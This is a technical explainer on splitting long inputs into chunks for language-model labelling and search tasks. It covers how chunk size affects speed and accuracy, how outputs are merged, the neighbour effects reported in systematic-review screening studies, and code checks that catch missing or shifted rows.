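Chunking helped in every task except the last, where the model reads a long script and has to work out which character's name is missing. The clues lie in how the characters talk to each other across many scenes. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, Llama's score dropped to 4, which suggests that cutting the script into small pieces destroys information. But both models also did badly with the whole script, so this task is hard for them either way.

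On number search, both smaller models scored higher with chunks than GPT-4o did with a single prompt (33). This is the clearest support for the idea that a weaker model with chunks can beat a stronger one without them. The researchers do not report a score for GPT-4o with chunks.

Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the scores makes chunking look better than it is. With 1,000-token chunks, Llama scored 44 on open questions, well below its 56 with a single prompt. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference on most tasks but lowered Llama's best score on open questions from 63 to 54. For a list of separate reviews, overlap has no obvious benefit, since a cut between two reviews leaves both intact.

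### Evidence from newer models

These models date from 2024, and newer ones cope much better with long inputs. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of chunking by testing Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. A lead model, which never sees the articles, sends a question to workers that each read one chunk. It collects their findings and can then ask a follow-up question. The comparison kept the lead model but gave a single worker the whole text.

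| Length of the text | Chunks of up to 4,096 tokens | Whole text in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| 56,000 | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| 112,000 | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| 224,000 | 83.1% | 71.1% |
| 896,000 | 85.4% | 53.1% |

Chunking made little difference up to 56,000 tokens and a large difference beyond that. The effect in the last row is somewhat inflated because that test required stretching the model's context window beyond its normal 262,000 tokens. Stretching does not explain the drop at 112,000 tokens, which is within the normal window.

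DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, declined only slightly as the text grew. At its highest reasoning setting and with the whole text in one prompt, it scored 82.0% at 7,000 tokens and 78.9% at 896,000. Its loss grew much more slowly than linearly, from 0.20 to 0.24 while the text became 128 times longer. But each question depends on only a few facts, so this result, like other retrieval results, is weak evidence about a task in which every row matters.

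Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026), in *ChunkRank*, also found no benefit from chunking on fairly short documents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 factual questions about texts of more than 8,000 tokens, given either whole or in chunks of 6,000. The scores were 35% and 36% on one set of questions, and 57% and 59% on another. With 100 questions in each set, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

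On HotpotQA, splitting the text into chunks lowered the score from 55.1% to 34.6%. The test was deliberately severe. It cut texts averaging 1,300 tokens into pieces of 256, showed each worker the question only once, and had no step for combining facts from different pieces.

The contrast with PARSER shows that a question spanning several chunks can still be answered after the split, as long as there are several rounds. To find out which of two films' directors died first, the lead model can query the chunks for the name of each director, then for their dates of death. A fixed question sent once to every chunk can't do this, because a worker whose chunk contains a date of death has no information showing that the date is relevant.

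Li and colleagues also compared PARSER with MemAgent, a system that reads the chunks in order and carries a running summary from each to the next. At 896,000 tokens, MemAgent scored 72.9% with the same small model. In a separate test, MemAgent's accuracy dropped sharply when the facts appeared in the reverse of the order the question needed, while PARSER's barely changed. This is another reason to process each chunk of reviews without carrying over a summary of the earlier ones.

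### Tasks that need all the rows

Sometimes a small change to what the workers return is enough. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number, and one chunk contains 3, 8 and 15 while another contains 5, 9 and 20. If each worker follows the original instruction, they return 8 and 9, and the manager cannot recover the correct answer, 5. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager can find it.

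The planner in Xu and colleagues' system solved this by having each worker return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. The manager then receives 3, 8, 5 and 9, and picks the second smallest, 5. The same method works for any rank K if each worker returns its K smallest numbers. A number among the K smallest in the whole list has at most K − 1 numbers below it, so it must also be among the K smallest in its own chunk.

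The researchers treat this as a reduction in aggregation loss, but by their own definitions much of it is a reduction in task loss, because the original format left out a number that even a perfect manager would have needed. The return format therefore deserves as much thought as the merging step.

Removing duplicates is harder. A thousand reviews form 499,500 pairs, but 20 chunks of 50 contain only 24,500 of them. If the order is random, about 95% of duplicate pairs are split between chunks, so no worker receives both copies. Sending every combination of two chunks would cover all the pairs, but it would take 190 calls and about 19 times as many input tokens. It uses fewer tokens to have a program find exact copies and shortlist reviews with similar wording, then have the model check only the shortlist.

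Grading on a curve has a similar problem. Suppose the best 100 of 1,000 essays should get the top grade, and the model gives it to the best five in each chunk of 50. Some chunks will have seven or eight of the top 100 and others only two or three, so about 16 of the 100 best essays would miss the top grade even if the model ranked every chunk perfectly.

It is better to have the model score each essay against fixed criteria, then let a program sort the scores and set the cut-off. The model then judges each essay separately instead of comparing them all. It may still be stricter in some chunks than in others, but including the same few scored examples in every prompt may reduce that risk.

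Sorting complaints into themes also goes wrong if each worker uses its own themes. One may label a problem "shipping" and another "late delivery". The user can instead choose the themes first, perhaps from a sample of reviews, and list them in every prompt.

| Task | What each call returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Label reviews | a label for each number | a program merges them |
| Count positive reviews | a label for each number | a program counts them |
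| Find the ten cheapest offers | the ten cheapest in the chunk | a program sorts them and keeps ten |
| Grade on a curve | a score against fixed criteria | a program sorts the scores and sets the cut-off |
| Find complaint themes | a theme from a fixed list | a program groups the rows |
| Remove near-duplicates | a verdict on each shortlisted pair | a program removes the copies |
| Identify a speaker from a long script | clues | a model combines them, often badly |

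Totals should always come from code. If each worker returns only a count, omissions stay hidden, as they do in a single prompt. A manager that adds up 20 counts may also get the sum wrong. Even a total computed in code can be wrong if the model mislabels more items in one direction than the other. If it calls 2% of 500 negative reviews positive and 1% of 500 positive reviews negative, the count of positives will be about five too high.

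### Letting the model decide how to split

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model decide how to split the input. Their software stores the long input as a variable in a programming environment and shows the model only a short description of it. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. The code can store the results in variables, and the model can return one of these variables as the final answer, so the answer can be longer than any single call could write.

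The tests used questions from OOLONG that require a label for almost every row, and a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for all pairs of users who meet some condition. The GPT-5 system sent its further calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Scores are out of 100.

| Model and method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, code only | 36.0 | 43.9 |
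| GPT-5, code and further calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, one prompt | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code only | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code and further calls | 48.0 | 23.1 |

The further calls matter because code alone can't judge what a sentence means. Without them, Qwen3-Coder had to rely on keywords. The very large gain on OOLONG-Pairs is partly due to the length of the answers, which can contain thousands of pairs. A program can easily write a list that a model would otherwise have to produce one token at a time.

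One run shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Qwen3-Coder sent out 787 questions for labeling in batches of about 100, stored the labels, found 131 users who met the condition and generated all 8,515 pairs in code. This is almost the same procedure as in the running example, though the task seems to need every row at once. But the model then repeated the work several times to check it, and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer instead of using the stored list.

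In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to decide which of two labels was more common among 3,182 questions. It counted the labels in code, but the loop in the published log covers only the first 1,000 questions. The answer happened to be right. Moving the work into a loop doesn't prevent a model from stopping early if the model chooses where the loop ends.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other models and found less consistent gains. On OOLONG, the method raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2 from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because the model had found answers but put them in long explanations that the scoring program rejected. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a piece of code instead of the answer. Each result comes from only 20 questions, but Kimi K2's drop of more than 26 points is large enough to take seriously.

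When the further calls could make calls of their own, both models' OOLONG scores fell again. In the original study, this extra level of calls slightly helped GPT-5 on OOLONG but hurt Qwen3-Coder, whose code often contained errors. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse when it could delegate work to copies of itself.

Having a model plan its own split is useful when nobody knows in advance how to divide the task. The right way to divide a list of reviews is obvious, so a fixed loop of a few lines of code can cover every row and return the stored labels without starting over.

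### Chunks with nothing to find

Every review has a sentiment, so every chunk in the running example contains an answer. But when the user is searching for something, such as a review that mentions a battery fire, most chunks contain no answer, and a worker may invent one.

In *LONGAGENT*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in an early system built on Llama 2 7B, where a leader sent questions to workers that each read one chunk. Workers were often right when their chunk contained the answer, but frequently made one up when it didn't. Training on more examples without an answer raised the share of correct refusals from 51.0% to 78.6%, but accuracy on questions that had an answer fell from 83.3% to 78.3%.

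Even at the better refusal rate, if one chunk out of 20 contains the answer, the other 19 would produce about four invented answers on average. A vote among the workers could then select a wrong answer. In one example, workers were asked where a researcher had published an article. Twenty-two named the *Wall Street Journal*, and only one gave the correct answer, the *Yale Law Journal*.

When two workers disagreed, Zhao and colleagues joined their chunks and asked the question again. Once the model had the right passage, it usually dropped the invented answer. Joining the chunks raised accuracy by an average of 18.9 percentage points. The method also found the *Yale Law Journal*, because the outcome depended on the text rather than the number of votes.

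Newer models are much better at leaving a chunk blank, and this ability still matters a great deal. Nautiyal and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the answers from different chunks, and found that taking the first non-blank answer worked at least as well as ranking the answers by how closely they matched the question. This rule works because the workers have already done most of the selection by returning nothing for other chunks. On questions from one dataset where Claude Haiku 4.5 had given two or more answers, the rule was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% and 18.6% for two ranking methods.

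A search prompt should therefore state that "none" is an acceptable answer and that most chunks may contain no match. The program can then discard the "none" answers and store each remaining answer with its review number, so that a person or another model call can check the original review.

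## How large a chunk can be

The chunk size of 50 rows in the running example was arbitrary. Smaller chunks need more calls, each of which takes time and repeats the instruction, while larger ones bring back the problems of a long prompt. Most of the saving from making fewer calls comes from the first few rows added to each call, so there is rarely a good reason to use chunks close to the sizes at which models collapse.

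### What each call costs

Qu, Madden and Li (2026), in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, timed five models on five workloads of 100 documents each. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with reasoning switched off. In four workloads, the models decided whether a film review was clearly positive, whether a tweet was ironic, which of four emotions a tweet expressed, or whether a paper's abstract matched a research question. In the fifth, they extracted 41 kinds of clause from contracts averaging 9,800 tokens. Each prompt held up to 100 documents, or up to 10 in the contract workload.

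Batching made the work 1.5 to 14 times faster. It helped least with contracts, because writing the long answers took most of the time. Qu and colleagues describe the total time with a simple formula:

time ≈ ⌈D/b⌉ × (β₀ + β₁·N_sys) + β₁·n_in + β₂·n_out

- D is the number of documents and b the number per call, so ⌈D/b⌉ is the number of calls, rounded up.
- β₀ is the fixed overhead of a call, which includes network delays and waiting in the provider's queue.
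- N_sys is the length of the instruction in tokens, and β₁ is the time the model takes to read one token.
- n_in is the total length of the documents.
- n_out is the total length of the answers, and β₂ is the time the model takes to write one token.

Only the first term depends on the chunk size. For Gemini 3 Flash on film reviews, the fitted values were 1.04 seconds per call, 0.000043 seconds per input token and 0.0043 seconds per output token. The overhead of one call is therefore equal to the time the model takes to write about 240 tokens, or 30 lines of the running example.

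With these values, reading the 1,000 reviews takes 5.8 seconds and writing the labels takes 34.8 seconds, regardless of chunk size. The table adds the overhead of the calls. Its fourth column assumes that the provider accepts 20 calls at once without slowing down.

| Reviews per call | Calls | Time, one call after another | Time, 20 calls at once | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,088 seconds | 54 seconds | 286,000 |
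| 8 | 125 | 172 seconds | 10 seconds | 154,750 |
| 50 | 20 | 62 seconds | 3 seconds | 139,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 51 seconds | 5 seconds | 137,500 |

Chunks of 8 already achieve 88% of the time saving that chunks of 100 offer when the calls run one after another. This agrees with the measurements. Across the 25 combinations of model and workload, batches of 8 captured 68% to 100% of the largest saving, with a median of 89%. (The 100% figures come from contracts, where the largest batch was 10.)

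When many calls can run at once, chunks of 100 are slower than chunks of 50 because the work is split into only ten calls, each with twice as many lines to write. Large chunks save the most time for users whose provider limits how many calls they can send.

Qu and colleagues recommend a default of 8 rows per call. They derive it from b = √(β₀/τ), where β₀ is the fitted overhead and τ is the smallest time saving per document that justifies adding another row to each call. They set τ at 0.02 seconds, which gives sizes from about 4 to 9, a slightly wider range than the 5.8 to 9.2 stated in the paper. With τ at 0.001 seconds, the size for Gemini 3 Flash would be 32. The recommendation is therefore based on when time savings become small by one reasonable standard, and it doesn't take accuracy into account.

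When rows arrive one by one, chunking also adds delay, because a row has to wait until its chunk is full. *Continuous Prompts* (2025), a paper on processing streams of text, gives the longest wait as (T − 1)/λ for chunks of T rows arriving at rate λ. If ten reviews arrive per minute, the first review in a chunk of 50 waits almost five minutes.

### How far accuracy holds up

Qu and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy at any size they tested. On film reviews, Gemini 3 Flash stayed about 90% accurate from 1 to 100 reviews per call. Separating the documents with JSON, Markdown or bullet points made no significant difference, and neither did putting the instruction after the documents.

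This is encouraging, but the test could easily have missed a small loss in accuracy. With 100 documents and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Only one of the 100 abstracts was relevant, so the scores on that workload were unstable. The largest batch of short texts was a single call, which provides little evidence about rare failures. Qu and colleagues did not test batches above 100, models with reasoning switched on, or exact totals.

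Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on a much larger sample of 3,962 tweets. Six stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets in batches of up to 100. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and GPT-5-nano's accuracy had already begun to fall in batches of five. They recommend 25 to 100 tweets per call for most current models, and point out that the loss in this range is smaller than the 6% to 21% disagreement between human coders.

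They also varied the number of questions about each tweet. In batches of 25 tweets, asking up to ten questions at once lowered the scores of seven of the models by at most 2.2 points, while asking 25 lowered them by 1.6 to 6.1 points. Padding the four-question prompt to the length of the 25-question prompt did not lower scores, so the extra questions caused the loss. If a user wants both large chunks and many labels per row, the combination is therefore worth testing.

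Limits this high are recent. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) introduced the technique, using two to six questions per prompt with OpenAI's Codex. With six questions, accuracy dropped noticeably on four of the five datasets examined, and it fell faster when the inputs were longer. *BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its accuracy was 90.6% with one question per prompt, 87.8% with 32 and 72.8% with 64. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 86.8% with one question to 70.0% with 32.

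### Evidence from literature screening

Researchers who write a systematic review start by sorting hundreds or thousands of abstracts into those to read in full and those to exclude. This task is close to the running example, except that the abstracts are harder to judge, most are irrelevant, and missing a relevant one is a serious error.

*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 790 references from a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks, 93 of them relevant. The models decided whether to include each reference and gave a one-sentence reason, working in batches of 1 to 790. The researchers ran each combination of model and batch size ten times and measured sensitivity, the share of relevant references that a model included.

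All four models returned complete, readable tables for batches of up to 200 references. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed all 790 references in one prompt with a sensitivity of 0.98. GPT-5 was just as accurate up to 200 references but never returned a usable table at 400.

GPT-5 mini's failure was more dangerous because a program that only counted rows would not have caught it. Its sensitivity fell from 0.99 at 100 to 0.88 at 200 and 0.48 at 400. At 400 it still returned a valid table in all ten runs, with one retry, but it missed about 48 of the 93 relevant references.

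Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 0.85 with one reference per prompt and 0.98 with 200, so single references were not always best. Fagerberg and colleagues kept the references in the same order in every run, so each one had nearly the same neighbours each time. Their narrow confidence intervals therefore leave out any variation that different neighbours would cause.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) examined that variation more closely in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*. They had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini screen 6,642 studies from five software engineering reviews, first one at a time and then in shuffled batches of 20. They chose that size partly because Fagerberg and colleagues had found much larger batches to be safe.

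Batching reversed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review. Whether batching raised or lowered the share of studies included depended on how many of the studies were relevant. The table shows the change in that share for each model, in percentage points.

| Relevant studies in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
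| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more studies when few were relevant and far fewer when about half were. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a moderate share of each batch. In the review with 2.9% relevant studies, over half of the batches of 20 would contain no relevant study, so including even a small share of each batch would produce many false positives. However, only one review was balanced, so the large drop in the last row may have another cause.

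Telling the models the true share of relevant studies did not correct this. In batches, adding that sentence to the prompt changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, which also suggests that Llama's reversals were not random noise. The evidence against noise is weaker for GPT-5-mini, because the same addition changed up to 9.3% of its decisions. Pipal and colleagues report that users cannot turn off the random variation in its answers.

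The overall scores did not show how many individual decisions changed. In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. F2 penalises missed studies more than false alarms. The same could have happened in the tests by Qu and colleagues, who report accuracy for each batch size but not how many labels changed.

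### Why the same row can get different labels

Moving a row to another chunk changes its neighbours, its position and the answers that come before it. Most labels stay the same because the text leaves little doubt. But an ambiguous review such as "It does the job" may seem positive after ten furious complaints and negative after ten glowing recommendations.

Lin and colleagues show this with a question about whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament. They shuffled the batch five times, and the passage with the answer was next to the question each time. The model answered correctly when the question was in position 1, 6 or 12, and wrongly when it was in position 4 or 8.

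*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models made yes-or-no judgments about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The model's usual verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where the model's answers had varied in a fresh conversation as on other items.

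The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but by the paper's own definition of its bias score, a history of mostly "no" made another "no" less likely. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as 50. Those judgments were turns in a conversation rather than rows in one prompt, but if the same holds within a prompt, cutting chunks from 50 rows to 8 would not remove the influence, and each row would have to be sent alone.

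Neighbouring rows can also affect a row's score. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), a model scored batches that began with either irrelevant or highly relevant documents, followed by the same fairly relevant ones. According to Temkit's summary of the results, the model judged the later documents more strictly when the batch began with highly relevant ones. Such comparisons could also explain part of the pattern in systematic reviews, since a borderline study looks better among irrelevant studies than among good ones.

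Processing items together sometimes improves accuracy. On a task with six topic categories, several models in Pipal and colleagues' study became more accurate in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets clarified the boundaries between categories. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) presents a method that deliberately uses comparisons within a batch. Grouping similar items raised the method's accuracy from 74.0% to 76.8% on fraud detection and from 88.7% to 90.2% on spam. But Cheng and colleagues found no gain from grouping similar questions in ordinary batches, and on one dataset doing so lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 70.4%.

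For ordinary labelling, the influence of neighbouring rows is another reason to shuffle a sorted file. In a file sorted by product, the model would compare each lukewarm review with others of the same product, which could distort the comparison between products. Shuffling spreads this influence across all products. It cannot correct a drift towards a moderate share of positive labels when the whole dataset is mostly positive or mostly negative, because every shuffled chunk has the same imbalance.

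To recover accuracy, Lin and colleagues had the model label the same rows several times in different orders and took a majority vote. With 32 questions per prompt, five votes raised GPT-4's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.6%, the same as when it answered one question per prompt. With 64, even nine votes raised it only to 86.3%. To save tokens, they also developed a version that stops voting on a row once the model has given the same confident answer in two consecutive votes.

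Voting is worthwhile when the instructions and examples are much longer than the rows. They aren't in the running example, so five votes with chunks of 50 would take 695,000 input tokens, more than twice the 286,000 needed to label each review alone.

### Shorter reasoning in batches

Qu and colleagues switched reasoning off, but for models that use it, batching can save far more than the overhead of a call. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 questions from 13 benchmarks, in batches of 1, 5, 10 and 15. With 15 questions per prompt, average reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710. At Gemini 3 Flash's writing speed, that would cut the reasoning time per question from 13 seconds to 3.

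Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2% when questions were batched, partly, it seems, because models sometimes overthink a question asked alone. When asked to join the last letters of five names, DeepSeek-R1 found the answer early, then kept rechecking it for more than 5,000 tokens until the call timed out. It answered the same question in a batch without this problem. Telling a model to be brief worked much worse than batching. On a number puzzle, a limit of 100 reasoning tokens shortened o1's reasoning by only 17% and lowered its accuracy from 96% to 45%.

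The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in tokens. The evaluation used only 100 questions from each benchmark, and more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average improvement came from one benchmark, where its score rose from 71% to 97% while o1's barely changed. Srivastava and colleagues offer several explanations for the shorter reasoning, such as that brief early answers lead the model to keep later ones brief, but they did not test these explanations separately.

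Reasoning less about each item may save effort in a batch of 15 but lead a model to neglect items in a much larger batch. Chen and colleagues found that their models often reasoned about only a small part of a 2,000-item list, and that item order affected the verdict even with 100 items. A test with 15 questions therefore cannot show that a reasoning model will give enough thought to each of 100 rows.

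### Choosing a size

No single number suits every model and task, but a short trial can find a good one. The team behind *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis*, which screened the titles of medical trials, settled on 25 titles per prompt in this way. For the running example, a trial could go as follows:

1. Label about 300 randomly chosen reviews by hand.
2. Have the model label them one at a time, as Hida and colleagues advise, to get a baseline.
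3. Shuffle them and repeat the test with chunks of 8, 25, 50 and 100.
4. For each size, count missing rows and compare the labels with the baseline row by row.
5. At the most promising size, run exactly the same chunks again, then shuffle the reviews into new chunks and run them once more.
6. Choose the smallest size that gives most of the saving, provided its labels are good enough.

The row-by-row comparison in step 4 is much more sensitive than comparing two accuracy figures. If chunks of 50 change 20 labels, making 15 worse and 5 better, accuracy falls by only 3.3 points, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Comparing the share of positive labels at each size also helps, since a drift in one direction distorts any total.

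Step 5 separates the influence of neighbouring rows from random variation. If 2% of labels change when the model gets identical chunks again and 7% change after shuffling, the new neighbours and positions probably account for about five percentage points. The rows that change are likely to be borderline, so a person may want to read them.

When a label is rare, a random sample may contain too few examples to measure how many the model misses. If only 3% of the rows are relevant, a sample of 300 contains about nine. Adding known relevant rows solves this, but it is better to scatter them among enough unlabelled rows that each chunk still resembles the real data.

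A sample of 300 also fills only three chunks of 100. Even if all three come back complete, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. After 20 complete chunks, the upper limit is 14%. Checking for missing rows requires no hand labels, so the user can run this part of the trial on many more chunks of unlabelled reviews.

Finally, the program should limit the tokens in a chunk as well as the rows. Fifty average reviews have 6,800 tokens, but 50 of the contracts in Qu and colleagues' tests would have 490,000. A simple rule closes the chunk when it reaches either limit:

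```
chunk = empty
for review in shuffled reviews:
    if chunk is not empty and
       (chunk has 50 rows or
        tokens in chunk + tokens in review > 10,000):
        send chunk
        chunk = empty
    add review to chunk
send chunk
```

With these limits, most chunks hold 50 reviews, chunks of long reviews hold fewer, and a 9,800-token contract shares its call with little else. The row limit should be lower if each row needs a long answer. In a keyword-writing test in *Factorized and Vectorized Execution*, GPT-5.2's results got worse in larger batches, largely because it left rows out of the output.

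## Checking every row of the output

Splitting the work makes missing rows and shifted labels less common, but it doesn't reveal those that remain. An ordinary program can compare every output row with the input almost instantly and find most of the failures described at the start. It rarely finds a plausible wrong label, because spotting one requires understanding the review.

*StateGate* (2026), which proposes moving rules from the prompt into code, gives a general reason to check this way. Unlike a model, a program applies a rule equally well however long the context is. This is true almost by definition, and it guarantees only that the program detects a violation, so the model still has to produce a correct row.

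### Checks that code can make

Suppose the model has to write each review's number, its first four words and its label:

```
412 | The zip broke after | negative
```

A program can then make these checks:

- *Format*: every line has three parts in the right order.
- *Identifiers*: the numbers in the answer are exactly the numbers in the chunk.
- *Duplicates*: each number appears only once.
- *Allowed labels*: every label is "positive" or "negative".
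- *Echo*: the copied words match the start of the review with that number.
- *Quoted evidence*: if the model also has to quote the phrase that decided the label, that phrase appears in the review.
- *Planted rows*: reviews with known labels, mixed in with the others, come back with the right labels.

In simplified code, the main checks look like this:

```
lines = readable lines of the answer
for number, review in chunk:
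    found = lines with this number
    if found is empty:
        report number, "missing"
    else if found has more than one line:
        report number, "repeated"
    else if label is not "positive" or "negative":
        report number, "label not allowed"
    else if echo is not the start of review:
        report number, "wrong review"
for line in lines:
    if its number is not in chunk:
        report line, "invented"
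```

The first loop goes through the input because a loop through the answer would never reach a missing row. The comparison should ignore capitalization, spacing and punctuation, which models often change when copying. If many reviews start with the same words, such as "I love this", the echo has to be longer to tell them apart.

If the reviews are numbered consecutively, the model can produce the right numbers by counting, without looking at the reviews. Random codes, such as K7Q2, should make the identifier check stronger because the model has to copy each one from the input.

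### A shift that passes a count check

Suppose a chunk contains reviews 401 to 450, and the model accidentally labels review 411 twice. Every later label moves down one line, and the last review never gets a label of its own. Part of the answer looks like this:

```
411 | Great fit and fast | positive
412 | Great fit and fast | positive
413 | The zip broke after | negative
414 | Smells of glue and | negative
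```

The answer passes the count, identifier, duplicate and label checks because it has 50 lines, every number from 401 to 450 appears once, and all the labels are allowed. However, 39 lines carry the label of the previous review. If half of those labels happen to be right, about 20 are wrong.

The echo check finds the mistake at line 412. Review 412 starts with "The zip broke after", but the echo on that line comes from review 411. Lines 413 to 450 fail in the same way.

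The model should echo the words from the review before it gives the label, so that it has just copied from the review when it chooses the label. It could still copy the right words and then give the label of a neighbouring review, but that seems less likely. Echoing four words adds about six tokens to each line, so the answer for a chunk of 50 reviews grows from 400 tokens to about 700.

A plausible wrong label is much harder to find. Suppose the model misses the sarcasm in "Great, another charger that lasted a week" and labels it positive. The row passes the number, echo and label checks. It also passes the evidence check if the model quotes "Great", because that word is in the review.

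Planted rows can reveal such errors, but they are more likely to do so across the whole run than within a single chunk. Two planted rows in each of 20 chunks make 40 in total. If the model mislabels 5% of rows independently, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of getting at least one planted row wrong. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 33%. Within a single chunk, two planted rows detect a 5% error rate only about 10% of the time. Planted rows also need to be about as difficult as the real reviews, since a model can label easy reviews correctly while misreading sarcasm in the others.

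The table shows which checks detect each failure.

| Failure | Line count | Identifiers and duplicates | Format and allowed labels | Echo | Quoted evidence | Planted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rows | usually | yes | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Repeated rows or extra numbers | usually | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Labels shifted by one row | no | no | no | yes | usually | sometimes |
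| Broken format | sometimes | yes | yes | no | no | sometimes |
| Early stopping | yes | yes | sometimes | no | no | sometimes |
| Different task | usually | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Label invented to fill a slot | no | no | no | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Plausible wrong label | no | no | no | no | rarely | sometimes |

If the model omits one row and invents another, the line count is still correct. The identifier check finds both errors and adds no overhead, so there is no reason to rely on the count alone.

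### Forced output formats

Many model providers let users force the output into a fixed format. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. If the format allows only the labels "positive" and "negative", the model cannot write "mostly negative".

An output format can also have one slot for each review, numbered 401 to 450. The software then blocks the end marker until every slot is full, so the model can't stop early or skip a number.

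But the format guarantees only that each slot contains an allowed label, not that the model read the review. If the model has lost its place or run out of reviews, it still has to fill the remaining slots, and the labels it invents are harder to detect than missing rows. A forced format can also hide refusals. In the quiz test, it would have turned the "Unable to comply" answer into a list of made-up answers.

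Allowing a third label, such as "not found", lets the model fill a slot without guessing. Requiring each slot to echo words from the review also helps, because the program can check them.

A forced format doesn't help when an answer reaches its length limit. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a standard way to describe AI benchmarks, gives an example with a reasoning model. AI agents wrote two programs that sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 489 questions about computer code. One program limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and got 15 invalid responses. The other used the provider's default limit and got none. Hidden reasoning probably counted towards the limit and sometimes used it up before the answer began.

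### When the check is wrong

Checks can also reject good answers. In another *Croissant Tasks* test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to mark regions in medical images. It scored 28.1 with one program and 14.4 with another, mainly because many of its answers didn't match the format the second program expected.

Anand and Chattaraj audited the checks for their study of stacked instructions and reversed 8.0% of the verdicts. They then made the checks more lenient about harmless differences, such as capital letters in a heading. When they compared 19 checks with about 500 human judgments, 18 agreed with people every time and the other agreed 80% of the time. Before trusting a new check, it helps to read a few dozen of the rows it rejected and a few it accepted.

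### Models are poor at noticing what is missing

Instead of writing these checks, a user might ask a model whether any rows are missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 14 models. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes on GitHub, then gave the models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The prompts averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

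The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its reported lines that were actually missing. A model that copies the whole original finds every missing line but gets a low score. The last two rows come from *Croissant Tasks*, which repeated the test with a later model.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
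| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, original prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, more general prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

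Models were much better at finding added text than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. On missing lines, the same models scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on code changes.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models detect added lines more easily than removed ones because a removed line leaves no token to attend to. In support of this, marking each gap with "<missing line>" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The markers also simplify the task itself, since the model only has to find each marker and look up what belongs there.

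Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would be less reliable at checking batches that have lost only one or two rows. But Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve the benchmark perfectly.
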